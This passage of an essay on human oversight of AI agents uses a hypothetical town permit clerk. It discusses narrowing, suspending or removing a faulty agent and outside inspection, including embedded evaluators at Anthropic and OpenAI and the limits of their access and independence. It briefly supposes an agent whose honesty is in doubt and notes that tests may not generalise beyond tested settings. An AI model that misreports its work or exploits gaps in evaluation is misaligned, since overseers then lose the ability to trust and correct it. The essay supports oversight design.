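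### Taking duties away

A host that has lost confidence in an agent can narrow its duties, have a person review its decisions, suspend it or remove it for good. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a national cyber agency, advises organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt their agents. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, it also wants them to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. A host can apply the same idea in reverse by withdrawing duties in steps as its confidence falls.

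The town should respond proportionately to the clerk that measured from the roof by narrowing its duties. The fault affects cases that involve boundaries, so there is no reason to stop the clerk booking inspections. Removing it at once would also harm people who had no boundary problem. If the town receives 300 applications a quarter and each takes a planner two hours, it needs 600 hours of planners' time. One planner works perhaps 450 hours a quarter, so a town with only one to spare would fall 75 applications behind each quarter.

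Immediate suspension is right when the clerk may be doing irreversible harm, or when nobody can tell how far a fault extends. It is also right when the clerk's honesty is in question, because human review works poorly if the reviewer relies on the clerk's own account of the facts. The town can decide later whether to remove the clerk, as Wikipedia's editors do after blocking a bot.

Gradual withdrawal can drag on without ever ending the clerk's role. A manager who chose the clerk may keep adding reviews and conditions because removal would look like admitting a mistake. The town can guard against this by deciding in advance what would end the role, such as a second serious fault of the same kind within a year, or any false statement by the operator about a test.

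Removing an agent can hurt people who depend on it, even when the removal is justified. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Residents are less likely to be attached to an AI permit clerk, but some will have half-finished applications, and some may have used it because it answered at night or in their own language. A contractor who used the agent instead of calling the town hall may no longer know whom to call. Planners who have not decided a simple case for years will be slow at first.

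If the town suspends the clerk, it should give notice where it safely can, pass open applications to a named planner with the clerk's notes attached, and honour permits already issued and promises already made. It should keep the old decisions available, since applicants will cite them. As a precaution, the town should also have people run the office without the clerk for one week a year, to check that they could still manage without it.

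### Inspectors from outside

Outside inspection could let people keep trusting an agent without relying on its operator's word. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That is a sensible minimum, because a firm that hopes to sell more of Anthropic's products has a reason not to embarrass the company.

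According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

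On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems to be right on the published terms, which give the evaluators only the resources each assessment needs.

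Employees also have to feel free to talk to inspectors. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two will tell inspectors less.

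Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank has no power to choose its regulator or decide what an examiner may see, whereas AI companies currently choose their evaluators and decide what they may see. In October the Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government itself place independent experts in leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). An expert with that duty at OpenAI in August could have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach weeks earlier, while an evaluator who only had permission to publish might not have.

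Even good inspectors cannot guarantee how an agent will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). METR staff working at a developer would also be unlikely to discover that one town's clerk measures porches from the roof. The town needs its own inspector, perhaps a county auditor who can read the clerk's instructions, draw decided cases at random and publish the results without the planning office's approval. If residents could add their own cases to the sample, those who suspect the town of hiding mistakes could check the auditor's work against cases they already know.
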